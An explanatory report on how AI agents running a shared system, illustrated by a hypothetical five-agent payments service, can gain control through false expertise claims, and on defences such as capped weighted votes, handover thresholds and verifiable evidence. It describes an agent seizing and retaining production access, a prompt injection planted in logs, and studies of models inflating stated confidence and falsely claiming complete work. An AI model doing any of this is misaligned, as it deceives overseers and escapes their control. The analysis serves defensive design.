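# False claims of expertise as a way to seize decision authority in AI agent systems

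## Why decisions move to the agent that knows most, and how that can be exploited

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a database connection, and exchanges messages with other agents or people. A company can have several agents run a large computer service, each monitoring and repairing its own part. The agents then need a way to settle which of them decides when a problem concerns them all. Decision authority is the power to choose an action for the whole system and have it carried out. The allocation rule is the procedure, written or informal, that assigns this authority.

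When something unexpected happens, one attractive rule is to give decision authority to whichever agent knows most about the problem. The rule's weakness is that agents mostly learn who knows most from one another. An expertise claim is an agent's statement that it knows something about the present problem that the others do not. A false claim that gains authority is a spoofed expertise claim, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

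The idea of giving decisions to whoever knows most is older than AI agents. It comes from research on people who do dangerous work with very few accidents, and those people had protections that a group of agents does not get automatically.

### Deference to expertise among people

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in technologies whose parts interact in complex ways and pass trouble quickly from one to the next. Researchers at Berkeley noticed that some hazardous organisations did far better than this theory predicted. Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that they chose a few of these to study: air traffic control, an electricity company, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered US Navy aircraft carriers.

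*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier whose crew has a steep formal hierarchy but works almost as a group of equals while aircraft are flying, because events on the flight deck move too fast for appeals up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can immediately stop flight operations, and has a duty to do so when he sees cause. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they do not penalise him for being wrong. Units plan the next day's flying largely by arguing with each other, and a superior gives a direct order only when they reach an impasse. A later study of two carriers, *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, also reports that men at the lowest levels made important decisions.

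In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) turned such observations into a general account of how people keep small errors from growing into disasters. They identified five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, close attention to operations, commitment to recovering from surprises, and underspecification of structures. The last means that decisions go to whoever has the relevant knowledge, regardless of rank. Weick and Sutcliffe later called this deference to expertise in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007).

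Only the decision about a particular problem moves, and everyone keeps their rank. According to *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's retrospective on the research, decisions migrate in emergencies and when the pace of work is high, but follow the hierarchy in routine operations. The sailor on the flight deck gets the power to call a stop, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken order to do something new. An agent that asks to run the whole system is asking for much more power than the sailor has.

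Refusing every claim of expertise would not solve the problem either. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a crew in New Mexico that lit a planned burn of 300 acres in May 2000 and found it more active than expected. At three in the morning the man in charge, Mike Powell, asked a dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request and wanted to wait for a supervisor, who came in at seven. The fire escaped that afternoon, and two days later strong winds drove it into the town of Los Alamos. It destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage. Weick and Sutcliffe see the dispatcher's wait as a plain case of deferring to authority when the people on the mountain had the expertise.

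The same fire may also have involved too much deference. Paul Gleason, who was renowned among wildland firefighters, took over from Powell on the first morning. Gleason knew his own limits, but Weick and Sutcliffe raise the possibility, which they call remote, that others watched the fire less carefully because they assumed he would catch any problem.

It is hard to say how much of the carriers' safety record comes from deference to expertise. The Berkeley group picked organisations that already performed well, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases by their outcome. In his 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety, Scott Sagan treated the group's work as an optimistic theory and Perrow's as a competing pessimistic one, and the debate has continued in journals since. The case studies show that migrating decisions and very low accident rates can occur together,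 but they cannot separate the effect of the migration from that of the training, spare capacity and constant checking that came with it. Anyone who copies only the migration is therefore adopting a practice that the researchers never observed on its own.

The idea that decisions should move to whoever knows most is easy to get wrong because it is easy to shorten. *Managing the Unexpected*, a brief page of advice from the University of Michigan, recommends shifting the leadership role in troubled times to the person or team with the greatest expertise for the problem at hand. A designer could paste that sentence into the instructions of a group of agents and have a working rule for allocating decisions, but the rule doesn't explain how to tell who has the expertise.

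### What protects the practice on a ship, and what agents lack

On an aircraft carrier, many of the people who hear a sailor claim special knowledge can judge the claim and contradict it if it is false. For each landing, sailors must set four separate engines, which control the cables that catch the aircraft, for its speed and weight. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be following the settings, and the experienced ones react almost at once to any departure from the expected routine. Rochlin and colleagues report that by April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. They credit the duplicate checks and the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs.

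Specialised agents may be unable to judge one another's claims. If only one agent can read the database's records, the others have little evidence for checking its account of them. Several agents may run on the same underlying model, which gives them some shared knowledge but also makes them prone to the same mistakes.

Deference worked on carriers even though the teams were not stable. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so, and half the officers are replaced each year, so credibility has to come from something other than long acquaintance. It comes from the chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move between similar ships, and from training that continues even at sea. Roberts counts trust and credibility among coworkers as one of the things this training produces. The Navy rebuilt the grounds for trust again and again, at great expense, and when one ship lost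 two weeks of its practice period, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

An agent's name is a weaker reason to trust its expertise than a chief's record is, because a company can replace the model behind the name overnight, and the agent may start each incident with no memory of the last one.

Weick and colleagues describe informal networks that form around a problem and dissolve when it passes. On a ship, the formal hierarchy is still there to return to, and Rochlin and colleagues credit formal rank with making the informal arrangements work. By contrast, a permission given to a software agent stays in force after the problem has passed unless a person or a program has withdrawn it or set it to expire.

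Agent systems have one advantage over a flight deck because they can record every message and command, along with their telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts a system records about itself). These records give investigators far more to work with than a sailor's memory, provided the records are reliable and somebody checks them before authority moves.

### A payments service run by five agents

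In a hypothetical example, five agents run a service that processes card payments for shops. Each agent monitors one part of the service and can normally change only that part.

| Agent | What it watches | What it can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Stored payment and customer records, and how fast they load | Database settings |
| Network | Traffic between the service, the shops and the banks | Routes and traffic limits |
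| Security | Logins, access keys and signs of intrusion | Blocks on accounts and keys |
| Billing | Charges, refunds and fees | Refunds and corrections |
| Deployment | The software versions in use | Release and withdrawal of versions |

The service handles 1,000 payments a minute, of which 5 normally fail. At 14:00, failures rise to 80 a minute. This is an anomaly because the normal procedures do not clearly cover the pattern, and it becomes an incident once the agents start to handle it. The on-call human engineer needs fifteen minutes to join.

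At 14:03 the database agent writes to the other four. It says it recognises the fault, in which stalled transactions hold on to records that new payments need. It says the repair will affect every part of the service, and it asks for control of production, the live system that handles customers' money. The company has adopted the Michigan advice as its allocation rule, so during an anomaly the agent that knows most decides for all five.

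The pressure to agree is considerable. The service is losing 75 more payments a minute than on an ordinary day, so waiting fifteen minutes for the engineer would mean losing 1,125 more. The dispatcher in New Mexico waited, and that went badly. But the four other agents have only a message as evidence.

### Five steps from an anomaly to lasting control

An attack that works through a claim of expertise has five steps.

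1. An anomaly occurs. Christine Pearson and Judith Clair, whose article opens the second volume of Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), define an organisational crisis partly by its unclear cause and partly by a belief that decisions must come quickly. Both conditions help a false claim, since the first makes it hard to refute and the second makes checking look expensive. The anomaly may be an accident, or the attacker may have produced it.

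2. An agent makes an expertise claim and so becomes the claimant. In the example this is the message of 14:03.

3. A handover follows, meaning the transfer of decision authority to the claimant. It can be as formal as a vote in which the claimant's voice carries extra weight, or as loose as four agents doing what the fifth one suggests.

4. The claimant acts on the whole system. A hostile database agent could now lift the security agent's blocks or send customer records out of the company, and describe either as part of the repair. One that is merely mistaken could restart the wrong component and lose the payments in progress.

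5. The claimant keeps control after the reason for it has gone. Failures may be back at 5 a minute, but the claimant reports that the fault could return, or leaves its wider access in place without mentioning it.

A genuine rescue starts with the same three steps. If the database agent had been right, the messages and the handover at 14:03 would have looked the same, and the shops would have benefited. A designer therefore cannot simply forbid the pattern. The differences appear at the fourth step, or sometimes only at the fifth, and by then the claimant can already do harm. Other agents may still miss the differences if they stop checking for themselves, as Gleason's colleagues may have done.

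The weak point is where an agent's claim of expertise leads others to hand it the decision. *Principle 5*, the chapter on deference to expertise in the third edition of Weick and Sutcliffe's book, opens with a quotation from Neil Agnew, Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes. They say that snake-oil salesmen and radiologists both meet the minimum criterion of expertise, which is that a group of people considers them experts. A rule that allocates decisions based on what agents say about themselves requires only that minimum.

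### Three claimants who could send the same message

Three quite different conditions could lie behind the database agent's message.

An outsider may have taken control of the agent, for instance by stealing its access keys or altering its standing instructions, and may be using the message to reach the rest of the system.

The agent may also be honest but working from planted text. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not reliably distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Logs are an obvious place to plant instructions because an error message may reproduce whatever a customer typed into a form. In the example, the outsider plants a line in the database log with a description of the supposed fault and a claim that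 the database agent must take charge of production. The agent then passes this on as its own finding.

People can be misled in a similar way by a bad source that nobody planted. Before the New Mexico fire, Powell rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale from 1 to 3, but the correct scale gave high difficulty a 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale on the internet, and none of the five federal agencies concerned had noticed. Weick and Sutcliffe point out that Powell applied the wrong scale correctly. It gave a low to moderate rating instead of moderate to high. Powell was qualified for burns of low complexity but not high, so he was in charge of the fire because of the wrong scale, though he had acted in good faith.

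Lastly, the agent may be sincerely overconfident. Nobody has tampered with it or its logs, but it has mistaken the current problem for a similar fault it has met before.

The allocation rule in the example takes the message as its input, and the message is the same in all three cases, so the database agent gets control of production each time. Checking the agent's intentions at 14:03 would not help much, because the mistaken agent and the one misled by its log would both pass an honest test. Either could do as much damage as the hostile one.

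The right repair depends on the cause. If an outsider controls the agent, the company has to cut off its access, replace its keys and treat everything it has reported lately as suspect. Questioning the agent further is of limited use, because the answers come from the attacker. If planted text caused the false claim, the company has to find and remove the text and work out which other agents have read it. Replacing the agent achieves little, since a new copy that reads the same log may well make the same claim. If the agent was overconfident, neither remedy helps, because a clean copy with clean logs can make the same wrong guess. The company then needs a way to test a diagnosis before anyone acts on it, and a record of how often the agent's diagnoses have been right.

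An incident seldom allows time to establish which of the three causes applies. Protection therefore has to work in the first minutes without knowing the cause, which can be investigated later.

### Claims of knowledge, identity and permission

An expertise claim is easy to confuse with two other statements that can also bring an agent control.

"I know that stalled transactions are holding the records" is a claim of knowledge. "I am the deployment agent", in a message from another sender, is a claim of identity. "The engineer on call has allowed me to change production" is a claim of permission.

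Computer security has long-established ways to check identity and permission. A system can check identity with a secret key that only the real deployment agent holds, and it can check permission by looking up what the engineer approved. Both checks rely on facts already on record, but no existing record can confirm whether the database agent is right about a fault that began three minutes ago. The other agents have to compare its diagnosis with the state of the service, which takes time and may require access that only the database agent has.

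Even good defences against impersonation and forged approvals do very little here, because the database agent's key is valid in all three versions of the example. The agent openly asks for permission, and bases its request solely on what it claims to know.

Agents often claim authority and expertise together. For example, the database agent might write that the engineer told it to take over because it has seen this fault before. The engineer's records can show whether the engineer gave that instruction, but not whether the agent has seen the fault. If the engineer had only the agent's word for that, the approval adds no new evidence about what is wrong with the service.

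## How a claim of expertise is turned into control

The database agent's 14:03 message does not change what the agent can do. The agent gains control only if the other agents, or the software that coordinates them, let it win a weighted vote, explicitly put it in charge, or follow its advice.

### A vote weighted by accuracy

Suppose the agents vote on whether stalled transactions are causing the failures. If some agents are right more often than others, a designer has good reason to give those agents more votes. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five people who judge independently, two of them right 90% of the time and three 60%. If one of the better two decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. With a simple majority vote, it is right 87.7% of the time. If the better two get three votes each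 and the others get one each, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The better two then decide the question whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

The best weights follow from a short argument. Let p be the chance that a voter is right. Assume that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. A voter says yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds on yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Yes is the likelier answer if the odds end up above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to add up the votes for each side, giving each voter the weight

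log(p/(1 − p)).

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) is the usual source for the rule that weights each vote by the log odds that the voter is right. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.847, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its yes vote counts as evidence for no.

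### When one agent outvotes the rest

In the payments example, if the other four agents are each right 70% of the time, their combined weight is 3.39. If the system assigns the database agent an accuracy of 99%, that agent's weight is 4.60, so it decides every vote, even when the other four all vote against it.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same kind of weighting is optimal for combining the answers of language models, and gives the exact accuracy above which one model outweighs all the others combined. Against four models with an accuracy of 0.7 each, that threshold is 0.7⁴/(0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), or about 0.967. A claimant that raises its believed accuracy from 0.96 to 0.97 can therefore no longer be outvoted, even if the other four all agree against it.

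The proof assumes the accuracies are known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) treats the harder case in which they have to be estimated. One shortcut is to ask the agents how confident they are. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test in which one model answered each question sixteen times, and weighting the answers by stated confidence beat a plain majority. The test did not include an agent that was trying to win the vote.

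*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for seven agents judging whether news claims were true. Each answer is weighted by the confidence its agent reports, from 0 to 1, and a separate setting controls how much an agent relies on its own view. In one arrangement, a central agent decides after hearing from the other six. With GPT-3.5, the central agent was right 80% of the time at the best setting, compared with 69% with no weights. But it was right only 67% of the time when it relied solely on the others' confidence-weighted answers, so the gain may have come mostly from trusting its own judgement.

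A weight proportional to confidence has a maximum, so an agent that reports 1.0 counts less than one and a half times as much as an agent that reports 0.7. The optimal formula is better when the accuracies are right, but it has no such limit. If a designer feeds self-reported confidence into it, an agent can give itself as much weight as it likes, which makes the formula more dangerous than proportional weighting when agents can make up their accuracies.

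Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, estimate each agent's accuracy from about 25 questions with known answers instead of relying on self-reports, and cap the estimate at 0.95. In one experiment, two of the three agents on a panel had instructions to argue for wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote was right 37% of the time, while a vote weighted by these estimates was right 73% of the time because the saboteurs' weights had turned negative. The method works only if saboteurs also misbehave during the measurement, since an agent that answers honestly until the incident keeps the weight it has earned.

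### What a cap does and does not prevent

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) also combines earned weights with a limit on any individual's influence. If the company in the payments example caps believed accuracy at 0.9, the database agent's vote has a weight of at most 2.20. The other four agents can outvote it if they all disagree with it, but if one of them sides with it, the two win by 3.04 to 2.54.

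How much this helps depends on what the claimant is really like. The table shows how often the five agents reach the right answer if the other four are each right 70% of the time and err independently.

| Rule | Claimant right 99% of the time | Claimant right 70% of the time | Claimant always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy 0.99, no cap | 99.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Believed accuracy capped at 0.9 | 98.4% | 76.6% | 24.0% |
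| One vote each | 91.4% | 83.7% | 65.2% |

The cap does almost no harm when the expert is real. It protects less well against a hostile claimant than it seems to, because any honest agent that gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same answer as the claimant, which is the support the claimant needs. The chance that at least one of the four honest agents makes this mistake is 76%.

The cap also depends on the other agents keeping their weight. Shapley and Grofman point out that a voter's best weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, while the power it brings depends on everyone else's. If two of the four agents abstain because they assume the database agent knows best, the other two have a combined weight of 1.69 and lose to a capped claimant, even if no other agent supports it. The same happens if all four vote but the claimant has persuaded the system that each of the four is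 right only 60% of the time. If the four agents share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, their combined weight should be lower than 3.39 to begin with.

A company also does better to ask its agents what the fault is than to ask whether the database agent is right. Independent agents that are wrong seldom pick the same wrong answer, so their agreement on a fault is stronger evidence than their agreement on a yes or no. With four possible faults, the formula of Ai and colleagues gives each of the four agents a weight of 1.95 and the uncapped claimant 5.69. If the four agree on a different fault from the claimant's, their combined weight is 7.78, and the claimant would need a believed accuracy of about 0.999 to beat them.

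### When a handover pays

A handover covers everything the claimant does until somebody ends it, whereas a vote settles only one question. The other agents have a reason to accept a handover because the claimant may know things it cannot show them. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models an employee whose private information nobody else can check. The organisation can let him decide, although his aims differ somewhat from its own, or keep the decision and do without what he knows. If the database agent could show the others the stalled transactions, they could decide for themselves and would have much less need for a handover.

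Let q be the chance that the claimant is right, B the gain from giving it control if it is right, and L the loss if it is not, both compared with waiting for the engineer. A hostile agent that happens to have diagnosed the fault correctly counts as wrong here, because giving it control still does the damage. On average, a handover pays if

qB > (1 − q)L, which is the same as q > L/(B + L).

Suppose the company values a quick repair at $50,000, or about $44 for each of the 1,125 extra payments that would fail during a fifteen-minute wait. A bad handover costs $500,000 in lost payments or leaked records. Handing over control is then worthwhile only if the claimant is more than 90.9% likely to be right.

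Suppose also that agents made 310 such claims in past incidents, of which 300 were true and 10 were false. If the new claim is typical of them, q is 300/310, or 0.968, and a handover gains the company about $32,000 on average. The company would stop gaining from handovers if there were 30 false claims for every 300 true ones. An attacker who can cause anomalies can push q down towards that point. A ceiling, a limit on the claimant's actions that no claim can raise, makes handovers safer by lowering L.

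A simple weighted vote is not enough to authorise a handover with these stakes, because it picks whichever answer is likelier, while the handover needs odds of more than 10 to 1. Even if the uncapped claimant that outvoted all four colleagues is right 99% of the time, their unanimous disagreement lowers the chance that it is right this time to 77%, short of the 90.9% that those odds require. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers such cases by letting the decision-maker's preferences shift the rule, for instance towards a qualified majority. Here the yes side would have to win by at least 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. The uncapped claimant would need one ally to reach that margin, and a claimant capped at 0.9 would need three.

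An organisation can hand over part of its authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats the AI system's authority as a share between 0 and 1. The organisation carries out a blend of the system's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, and adjusts the share as evidence comes in. The system's reported confidence is recorded separately and does not count as trust. Blending suits an investment portfolio, which Dixon uses to test the idea. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to restart a database, although the company could still give the system authority over only some actions.

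### Why the claim itself may add nothing

The message of 14:03 says that the agent recognises the fault. Whether this should raise q depends on how often agents say so when they are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the claimant is right as

old odds × (how often true experts make the statement ÷ how often false ones do).

Suppose the sentence "I have seen this fault before" appeared in 270 of the 300 true claims in the company's records and in 9 of the 10 false ones. That is 90% of each group, so the ratio is 1. Of the 279 claims with the sentence, 270 were true, which is 0.968, the same share as among all 310 claims. A reader who ignored the sentence would therefore reach the same estimate, even though it sounds like evidence.

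The high starting figure comes entirely from past incidents. A company with no such record might start from even odds, and the same message would leave q at 0.5, far below the threshold. To get from even odds to the required 10 to 1, the claimant has to provide evidence that true experts can produce more than ten times as often as false ones. A confident tone fails this test because it is easy to imitate, and an agent may sound confident for reasons unrelated to being right.

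### Control without a transfer

An agent can also run an incident while everyone's permissions stay the same. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves what he suggests, for fear of choosing something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could have overruled him.

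This is rational for the superior, and it becomes more common during an incident. A superior who supervises too many activities learns less about each. Urgency also leads her to investigate less, because the project earns nothing while she investigates. If the deadline is short enough and she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without looking. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project mainly benefits himself might gain by proposing it late, when she has less time to overrule him, although the delay could also make her suspicious.

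Suppose the engineer joins the payments incident and finds that the database agent has written two options: let it restart the system with full access, or accept continued failures. The engineer approves the restart. A human formally made the decision, but the database agent chose the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists' distinction to this situation, in which managers keep final approval while an AI system draws up the options. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the approval risks being a formality, and the person may be blamed for an outcome they could not control.

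Vote caps and handover thresholds don't limit this kind of influence, because it involves no vote or handover. The permission records would show only that an authorised engineer approved a restart. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, which a company could easily do from its agents' logs. They warn that the count can mislead, because subordinates who expect a refusal may not make the proposal.

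The model's case for approving blindly assumes that the subordinate's favourite project benefits the superior on average, which is not true of a hostile agent's proposals. In a variant of the model that includes a harmful project, even a superior who knows nothing herself can do better than approve blindly, if she can verify the subordinate's information. She can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. An engineer could likewise refuse any restart until the database agent shows, in records the engineer can check, that no payments in progress will be lost.

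### The cost of ignoring a real expert

In the example, accepting a false claim of expertise costs a company $500,000, while refusing a true one costs it the $50,000 it would have gained. Of the 310 past claims, 300 were true and 10 were false, so refusing them all would have prevented $5 million in damage but given up $15 million in gains from prompt repairs. Because accepting a false claim costs ten times as much as refusing a true one, an extra check on claimants is worthwhile only if it turns away fewer than ten real experts for each false one it stops. That limit is lower once the cost of the delay is counted.

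Groups of AI agents can give an expert too little weight even when they know who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents tasks such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent in each team received the expert information. Even when the researchers told a team which agent was the expert and urged the team to defer to it, the team's error on the Moon task was 82% larger than the expert's own. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse.

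The researchers saw the same weakness with stronger models on a set of very hard exam questions. Teams that did not know who the expert was got 28% right. They would have got 47.5% if they had always followed a member with the right answer when there was one. Telling them which agent was strongest on each question raised the score to 36%, but they still failed to use much of the expert's knowledge.

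The habit of compromise can limit the damage from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. This probably would not protect the payments service, though. A team can average a bad ranking with three reasonable ones, but at 14:03 the four agents have to decide whether the database agent gets control of production, and there may be no safe compromise.

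## Why an agent's stated confidence is weak evidence

Suppose the other four agents ask the database agent how sure it is, and it answers 95%. That is above the 90.9% required for a handover, so if they trust the number, they should give it control. But the agent may have a reason to exaggerate, or it may believe the number and be wrong.

### When talk is free

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still convey information, but conveys less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

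A version of their model fits the payments service. A number from 0 to 1 describes how much access the repair needs, and only the database agent knows it. The others consider every value equally likely. They want to grant exactly what the repair needs, while the agent wants 0.1 more. If the others believed any exact figure the agent gave, it would report 0.1 more than the repair needs, so they can't rely on exact figures.

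A rougher message can still be credible. The agent can tell the others whether the need is below or above 0.3, and they grant the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. One that needs less prefers the smaller grant, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent wants at least 0.25 more than the repair needs, even the rough message stops being credible, and the others do best to grant 0.5 whatever it tells them. A hostile agent that wants full control regardless of the fault is well past that threshold.

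A company can make agents' claims more reliable by penalizing false ones, for example by withdrawing an agent's access for a month if its diagnosis turns out wrong. But this only deters an agent that knows it may be wrong. An overconfident agent will still make the claim because it doesn't expect to be penalized. A statement that others can verify, such as a list of stalled transactions that the billing agent can look up, is useful whatever the claimant believes or wants.

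### A game about reported confidence

Some agents are dishonest, and the listener seldom knows which ones. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with a user who decides in each of two rounds whether to give a task to an AI agent.

A finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort that she counts as a loss of 0.50, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 and risk a failure. Delegating is therefore better if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. The agent privately learns whether its chance is 0.85 or 0.15 and reports one of those two numbers. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

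An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often they get a task they can probably do. The user starts with a belief about the agent's honesty and ability and revises it over time. She sees every report but learns a task's outcome only if she delegated it.

Honest reporting by everyone cannot last in this game. If the user believes that all agents tell the truth, a report of 0.85 convinces her that the task was easy for the agent, and she blames bad luck if the agent fails. A strategic agent with a hard task can then report 0.85, take the fee and keep its reputation, so it has no reason to tell the truth.

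The user can allow for this, but only up to a point. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard, and half of all agents are strategic and always report 0.85 confidence. Of 100 tasks, the user gets a high report on the 50 easy ones and on 25 of the hard ones. The agent succeeds on about 62% of those 75 tasks, barely enough to justify delegating. If more than five in nine agents are strategic, the user does better by ignoring the reports and doing all the work herself.

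A strategic agent has some reason to hold back in the first round, because a failure there may cost it the second round's fee. If one failure would lose the user's trust and the agent cares enough about the second round, it bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on all of them.

### What a model did when it gained from being chosen

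Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025), in the agent's place. They told it its true chance of success, so that it could not simply be mistaken about its own ability. Over about 4,000 trials with different user beliefs and different weights on the two rounds, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

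If the payments company starts from even odds, it needs evidence that is more than ten times as common from true experts as from false ones. The model reported high confidence only 1.76 times as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. If a task is equally likely to be easy or hard, a report of high confidence raises the chance that it is easy to 64%.

The researchers calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the model reported, she could avoid only 29% of that loss, because the other 71% comes from information the reports no longer contain. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment did not measure. The 68% figure rose to as much as 85% when the researchers worded the prompt differently.

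They also gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. When they asked only for an answer and a confidence level, it was right 73% of the time and reported an average confidence of 82%. Inside the game, accuracy fell to 67% and average confidence rose to 86%. Of the answers with a reported confidence of at least 90%, 87% were right outside the game and 74% were right inside it.

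These results show what one model does when it has a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told it that it was strategic and earned a fee only if the user chose it, and they instructed it to maximise its total payoff. The experiment cannot show how often an agent with no stake in being chosen would inflate its confidence. Arghal and colleagues point out that a developer may create such a stake unintentionally by training models on users' approval, which can reward exaggeration. A similar stake could arise in the payments service if the company rated its agents by how many incidents each resolved.

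### Overconfidence without a motive

An agent can also misjudge itself when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

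| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A company that knew about these gaps could lower the estimates to match. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction of this kind removed almost all of the average error. But it would leave most estimates near 35%, because the model gave similar numbers to good and bad repairs. Given one repair that worked and one that didn't, it rated the working one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agent can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still be unable to tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones.

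Asking the second copy to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For Gemini and Claude, it may also have helped separate good repairs from bad ones, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether experiencing failure makes models less overconfident. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, that earned it $1 for success and lost it $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. After seeing its own failures, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time, though some became more cautious about accepting work. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. An overconfident database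 agent might likewise ask for control because it reasoned sensibly from a bad estimate of its ability.

The size and direction of the error vary between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates three-quarters of the way through programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro overestimated the success rate by 45 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated it by 10. A correction that suits the database agent's current model may therefore make its estimates less accurate after the company replaces that model. An agent's estimate of how long a repair will take warrants the same caution. In preliminary tests reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-5.5 estimated that its programming tasks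 would take 72 minutes on average, but they took 17.5.

Early confidence is especially weak evidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. When they compared successful attempts with failed ones, the successful attempt had the higher confidence in 85% of comparisons at the end, but in at most 60% halfway through. The models often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence referred to ideas they later dropped. Research questions differ from outages, but the database agent sent its message three minutes into the incident, when it had had little time to discard a wrong idea.

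Agents also misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent did not read every file, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. If the database agent says it has checked the whole log, the other agents should check the record of which parts it opened.

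### When an overconfident delegate is still the best choice

An organisation can sometimes do better with an overconfident delegate than with a calibrated one. In Espitia's model, overconfidence means reading too much into one's own information, which can help if the delegate would otherwise react too weakly.

In one of his examples, an organisation faces one of two equally likely situations, and wants an action of 0 in the first and 10 in the second. The employee prefers 3 and 6.33, which are closer to the middle. His private information about which situation holds is right 80% of the time. The organisation's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wants. If it decides without him, it chooses 5 and loses 25. A calibrated employee allows for the chance that his information is wrong, so he chooses 3.67 or 5.67, even closer to the middle, and the average loss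 is 20.1. An employee who treats his information as certain chooses 3 or 6.33, and the average loss falls to 17.9.

A network agent that is too reluctant to cut off traffic might be a similar case. In other cases, an underconfident delegate is better. Espitia describes a risk manager at a nuclear plant who agrees with the director about serious dangers but takes too few precautions when things look safe. The director should prefer an underconfident manager, who gives less weight to reassuring signs. Calibration is best if the delegate's aims match the organisation's in every situation, or differ by the same amount in each.

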